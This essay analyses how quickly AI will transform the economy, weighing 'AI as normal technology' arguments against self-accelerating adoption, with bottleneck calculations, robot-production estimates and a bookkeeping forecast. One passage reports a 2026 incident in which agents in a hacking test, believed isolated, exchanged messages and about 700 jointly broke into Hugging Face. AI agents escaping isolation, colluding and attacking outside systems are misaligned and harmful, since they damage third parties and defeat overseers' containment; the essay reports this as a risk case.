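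### The case that large effects take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI will transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". The two Princeton computer scientists don't expect its effects to be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Their argument has four main premises:

- AI affects the economy when people use it, not when a developer trains it.
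- A new method has to become a product, people have to start using the product, and organisations, laws and habits then have to adapt.
- Use and adaptation happen at the speed of people and institutions.
- Developers need lessons from real use to keep improving their methods and products.

In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gives an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage:

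| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Gap between capability and reliability |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

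Narayanan and Kapoor describe their prediction as the median outcome but give no probabilities, so it is hard to know how surprised they would be if AI transformed the economy in ten years.

### The case that AI will speed up its own adoption

Sarma and colleagues attribute the opposing argument mainly to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and a 2023 model by Tom Davidson. It concerns AI much more capable than today's:

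- AI that can do everything a remote employee does could join a firm much as a new employee would, using the same messages, documents and software.
- It could do much of the work of deploying itself, such as connecting to the firm's systems and learning its procedures.
- The firms and countries that used it first would gain an advantage, and their rivals would have to follow.

Davidson's model adds a feedback loop, in which AI that automates part of AI research speeds up the research needed to automate the rest. Under many of its assumptions, going from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can replace researchers takes a few years rather than decades. But the results depend heavily on uncertain inputs, and Sarma and colleagues know of no systematic independent replication.

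Slow adoption today is only weak evidence against the argument, because the argument is about future systems. Sarma and colleagues expect the dispute to be hard to settle gradually, since both sides can explain the current data. For example, rapid uptake with little effect on productivity could mean that AI is diffusing slowly or that firms are in the early part of a productivity J-curve. The individual premises are easier to test than the argument as a whole.

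### Can firms use AI workers without reorganising?

Replacing a factory's steam engine with a motor saved less than 1% of total cost. AI that replaces labour could save far more without any reorganisation. If office staff account for half of a firm's costs, and AI can do a fifth of their work for a tenth of the price, the firm could cut its total costs by 9%. If Griliches and Mansfield were right that profit speeds adoption, firms should switch to such AI much faster than factories switched to motors. To get the saving, though, the firm would have to cut jobs or move staff to other useful work.

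An AI worker would also need to know how the firm operates. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that examines the premises of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, cites their point that employees keep much of this knowledge in their heads. A new employee can learn it by watching and asking questions. AI that learned on the job equally well could do the same, but Sarma and colleagues say existing AI can't learn that well. This premise therefore depends on a specific advance that hasn't happened yet.

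Reliability is a separate problem. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a sepsis-prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their time specifying what AI should do and checking it. That would limit the savings. If checking took a quarter as long as doing the work, a worker could produce at most four times as much. A firm that trusted its AI enough to check only a sample of its work could gain more.

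### Can AI remove the obstacles to its own use?

Some obstacles to adoption are work that AI could do, such as moving data between systems, writing training material or preparing an application to a regulator. Others can't be removed without somebody's agreement. AI can prepare the application in an hour, but the regulator still has to approve it, and voters, customers or trade unions may still reject the result.

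*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) clarifies that its thesis doesn't require AI progress to slow down. It argues that even AI that improved itself would face limits outside its own design. Its example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm from not modernising. The paper also argues that AI often speeds up tasks that weren't bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made them fast. Lawyers and scientists may use the extra productivity mostly to compete with each other, by filing more documents or writing more papers.

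But one of their examples also supports the other side. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A supplier can get around people's habits this way for some software features, but not around a hospital's rules about who may prescribe drugs.

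They were also too quick to treat ChatGPT's early slowdown as typical. They wrote that its growth had slowed sharply, because it had gone from 100 million users to only about 200 million a year later. But it now reportedly has more than a billion weekly users.

Their premise that developers need lessons from real use fits some kinds of AI better than others. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo's self-driving cars, which have to handle real traffic and took two decades to develop, with AlphaZero, which reached superhuman chess in three hours by playing against itself. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra mentions that delays may also arise because people don't want to be guinea pigs while developers fix the faults.

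Programming is closer to chess, because a computer can run the code and check it. METR's time horizons were already growing fast when few firms had reorganised around AI, so progress on those tasks can't have depended on widespread reorganisation. Skills such as managing people or designing a drug trial are harder to practise in a laboratory. Researchers who expect fast timelines reply that general ability may carry over from programming to other work, but whether it does hasn't been settled.

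Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it automates the research that makes AI better. The concession is sensible, but it suggests that self-improvement matters more to their argument than they say elsewhere. Self-improvement wouldn't make much difference if limits outside AI held however capable AI became.

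### Does competition force others to adopt?

*Lab vs. Life* suggests that early adopters could be new companies, countries with little regulation, or firms that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. Cautious organisations would then have to adopt or lose business.

Firms built around AI could take over a market quickly, but not instantly. Suppose they have 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's doubles each year. They would have half of the market in a little under seven years, or in just over three if the ratio doubled every six months. Existing firms would probably react before then, which would speed up adoption further.

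Competitive pressure to adopt AI is weakest where customers can't easily leave. A government agency has no competitors, and new hospitals and electricity companies need permission to open. Among ordinary firms, AI has had little visible effect on profits so far, so those without it haven't yet lost many customers.

Public opinion could also slow adoption. Lambert (2026) argues in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* that society resists change more than it did in earlier industrial revolutions, and that AI has given most people hardly any tangible new goods to make up for the disruption. He thinks the whole process could take a century. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) similarly criticises forecasts in which AGI simply dissolves human institutions. Neither argument rules out fast change in a particular industry.

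### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a project takes $T$ years, and AI makes a fraction $p$ of it $s$ times as fast. If the steps follow one another, the project now takes

$$T_{new}=T\left(1-p+\frac{p}{s}\right).$$

If AI speeds up three years of work in a ten-year project tenfold, that work takes 0.3 years. The other seven years are unchanged, so the project still takes 7.3 years. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take seven years.

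The result changes a lot if AI also shortens the other stages. Suppose design takes three of the ten years, approvals and training take four, and construction takes three.

| What AI speeds up | Total time (years) |
|---|---|
| Design, tenfold | 7.3 |
| Design, tenfold; approvals and training, twofold | 5.3 |
| Design, tenfold; everything else, twofold | 3.8 |
| Everything, tenfold | 1.0 |

Once design takes only 0.3 years, speeding it up further can save at most 0.3 years, while halving the time for everything else saves 3.5 years. Forecasters who expect fast adoption therefore need evidence that AI will speed up the slow steps. More evidence that it is good at design would do little to support their forecasts.

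AI could also make some steps unnecessary. xAI, for example, put gas turbines beside its data centre instead of getting a faster grid connection. The formula can't represent such shortcuts because it treats the list of steps as fixed.

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical economy that produces only articles and buildings. Making writing 100 times as fast might only double the size of the economy, because people still want buildings and an article is a poor substitute for one.

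How much the economy grows depends on how readily people buy more of whatever becomes cheap. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If writing starts with a share $w$ of spending and becomes $s$ times as productive, and workers can move between the two industries, total output grows by a factor of

$$G=\left[w\,s^{\sigma-1}+1-w\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

With $w$ at one half and $s$ at 100, the results are:

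| Willingness to substitute | $\sigma$ | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| None: people want fixed proportions | 0 | 2 times |
| Some | 0.5 | 3.3 times |
| Enough to keep the shares of spending constant | 1 (limit) | 10 times |
| Complete: articles are as good as buildings | no limit | 100 times |

When $\sigma$ is zero, this reduces to the project formula. Nobody knows the right value of $\sigma$ for an economy with very capable AI, and it probably differs between industries. For example, an online course can replace some classroom teaching, but software can't replace a hip operation.

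Growth models also depend on assumptions about which tasks AI will eventually do. Epoch AI's GATE model, which Sarma and colleagues mention, combines a forecast of AI capability with a macroeconomic model of automation. In models of this general kind, a few tasks that only people can do may limit total output. If those tasks make up 10% of the work and people want the products of all tasks in fixed proportions, output can grow at most tenfold. If machines can do every task, that limit disappears, because they can also build more machines.

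### A rapid industrial expansion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of the research group Forethought consider what would happen if machines could do everything. They expect the industrial expansion to begin after AI has rapidly improved itself, and to be slower than that improvement.

In Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, AI starts by directing human workers. They estimate that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these gains would multiply physical output by about ten, which they think could take only a few years.

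That seems too fast. American factories increased their output by 64% in the whole of the 1920s, and the gain from AI would have to be about 14 times as large. The estimate also multiplies the gains as if nothing else would run short. Twice as many factory workers won't make twice as many goods without more machines, materials and power. Millions of office workers would also have to change careers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of adaptation to be slow.

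Next, robots would replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar argue that fully automated factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. They also expect growth to accelerate, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before its growth rate doubles. (Nanotechnology comes last in their sequence and is much more speculative.) In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and how natural resources might limit growth.

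Robot production now doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. The supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, currently limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is around 30 times present output, which must therefore be about 17,000. Going from 17,000 a year to a billion takes about 16 doublings:

| How fast production doubles | Years to reach a billion a year |
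|---|---|
| Every three years, as now | 48 |
| Every year | 16 |
| Every year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every five doublings | 9 |
| Every year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every doubling | 2 |

Demand probably wouldn't be the limit if the robots worked well. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. This figure excludes the cost of power, repairs and supervision, and assumes the robot works around the clock. At 40 hours a week, the robot would take 25 weeks to pay for itself, which would still make it an excellent investment.

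Supply is the bigger problem. Epoch AI notes that output can't grow much above its current trend until new factories open. Those factories would need steel, electricity and machine tools, so the industries that supply them would have to keep up. A seven-year wait for a gas turbine doesn't fit with an economy that doubles every year, unless robots also build turbine factories or make turbines unnecessary. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that its doubling times were too short for factories powered by solar panels, because of the energy needed to copy a factory.

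The wartime push for synthetic rubber is a weak precedent for rapid growth across a whole economy, because a single industry can grow quickly by taking workers, steel and power from other industries, which an entire economy can't do.

Doublings within a year or so would require nearly complete automation of mining, construction and power supply as well as factories. Until then, the slowest supplier limits growth. The argument is much more convincing about what fully automated industry could do than about when it will exist.

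### Inside AI laboratories, in other firms and in physical plant

AI can affect the world from inside the companies that develop it, through software they sell, or by changing physical equipment. An adoption lag estimated for one of these routes can be badly wrong for another.

AI laboratories have the fewest obstacles to using their own models. Their staff are enthusiastic, most of the work is on computers, and they don't have to wait for a product launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

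The laboratories' own figures show very fast adoption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully still needed human intervention.

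These are companies' measurements of their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had done. Programmers' impressions can also be badly wrong. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved much since, but that doesn't make self-reports more trustworthy.

An independent test gave a less favourable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an essay on two such case studies, titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

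Even accurate figures for AI's share of the work wouldn't show how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 35% faster. If it did half instantly, research would be twice as fast. A hundred thousand automated researchers would also have to share the chips that experiments need. But AI might choose better experiments or stop bad ones early, and this calculation leaves out those gains.

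Software sold to other firms spreads more slowly. The surveys of AI use implied takeover times of about 8 to 12 years under the loosest definitions of use, and they don't measure how long firms need to reorganise. A firm may also have to convince its auditors, insurers and customers. Still, vendors can send software updates to all their customers at once.

Physical changes take longest because they require building factories, power lines and robots. AI could help with design and permits much sooner than it could do the construction itself.

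Progress inside laboratories could therefore be rapid while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Sarma and colleagues note that some researchers find this especially worrying, because outsiders would know little about what AI could do until companies released it.

### Why some harms don't depend on widespread adoption

Average adoption matters for wages and productivity because these depend on what millions of people do. It matters much less for harms that a few people or systems can cause. If a billion people use AI and one in a million tries to do serious harm with it, that is a thousand people, whether or not the other users have reorganised their workplaces around it.

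In July 2026, AI agents caused harm without any outside users when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another exchanged messages, and around 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Lambert found that people whose daily lives AI hardly affects had heard about the incident but didn't know what to make of it.

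This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. They could reasonably reply that connecting agents to tools and networks is a kind of deployment, and that developers should control it accordingly. But they would then have to give up the idea that slow adoption by the public provides time to prepare.

Slow adoption can even make such harms worse, because defenders depend on widespread adoption more than attackers do. An attacker needs only one working system, but protecting everyone requires every organisation with the vulnerable software to install the fix. Some attacks would still face physical obstacles that have little to do with how many firms use AI. Someone making a biological weapon, for example, also needs materials and laboratory skills.

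Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend basing safety measures on what AI can do, and changes to workforce policy on its observed effects on the labour market. This would be sensible even if AI took 50 years to transform the economy.

### A worked forecast

Suppose we want to forecast when AI will do at least half of the bookkeeping at half of American firms with 250 or more employees, while people check the results. Bookkeeping is a useful test because it requires little physical equipment, but mistakes are costly and clerical workers have used AI less than researchers predicted.

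The forecast starts at the end of 2026, and each row of the table counts only the years after the previous row is complete. The ranges are judgements, and each should contain the true value about 80% of the time. One column assumes that people do most of the work of adapting, and the other assumes that AI does much of it, as Aschenbrenner expects.

| Stage | People do most of the adapting | AI does much of it |
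|---|---|---|
| AI keeps a month's accounts as reliably as a bookkeeper, for less money | 0.5–3 years | 0.5–3 years |
| A product works with firms' accounting systems and satisfies auditors | 0.5–2 years | 0.25–1 year |
| Half of the firms use it for some bookkeeping | 2–6 years | 1–3 years |
| AI does half of the bookkeeping at half of the firms | 2–10 years | 1–4 years |
| Total, 80% range | about 7–18 years | about 4–9 years |
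| Total, median | about 11 years | about 6 years |

The range for early use comes partly from the surveys. If the takeover time is 8 to 12 years, going from 10% to 50% takes 4 to 6 years, and a product that clearly saves money could spread faster. The range for reorganisation is wide because factories needed decades to get most of the benefit from electricity, but an accounts department might reorganise faster because it doesn't need a new building.

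Adding up the low and high ends of the ranges in the first column would give 5 to 21 years. The combined range is narrower because the stages are unlikely to be all fast or all slow. It assumes that the stages are independent and that each has a skewed (lognormal) distribution, which makes long delays more likely than equally large time savings. But a cautious industry might be slow at every stage, which would widen the range.

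If AI has a one-in-three chance of doing much of the adapting, the overall forecast is about 5 to 16 years (roughly 2032 to 2043), with a median of a little over nine years (around 2036). The one-in-three chance is the least certain number in the forecast, and it can't be estimated from historical averages because earlier technologies couldn't do this work.

Several observations would change the forecast:

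- Independent tests in which AI kept complete accounts for real firms for months would shorten the first stage. Another benchmark record wouldn't change much.
- If auditors accepted AI's work without checking every entry, the product stage would be shorter, and the savings would be larger. A major fraud or a costly court case would have the opposite effect.
- If firms that bought the product in 2028 handed over half of their bookkeeping much sooner than those that bought it in 2027, AI might be doing more of the adapting. Falling spending on consultants and installation would point the same way.
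- If more firms bought AI but gave it no more of the work, the last stage would need a longer range.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two more general triggers for reconsidering long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would make it more likely that AI could handle its own deployment, although the laboratories' figures would need independent checks first. For physical industry, robot production doubling much faster than every three years would be a better sign than any development in bookkeeping.

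The size of each change depends on how much more likely the observation is under one column than under the other. Suppose faster handover by later buyers is three times as likely if AI is doing much of the adapting as it is if people are. Observing it would then raise the chance that AI is doing much of the adapting from one in three to three in five, and the median wait would fall from a little over nine years to about seven and a half.
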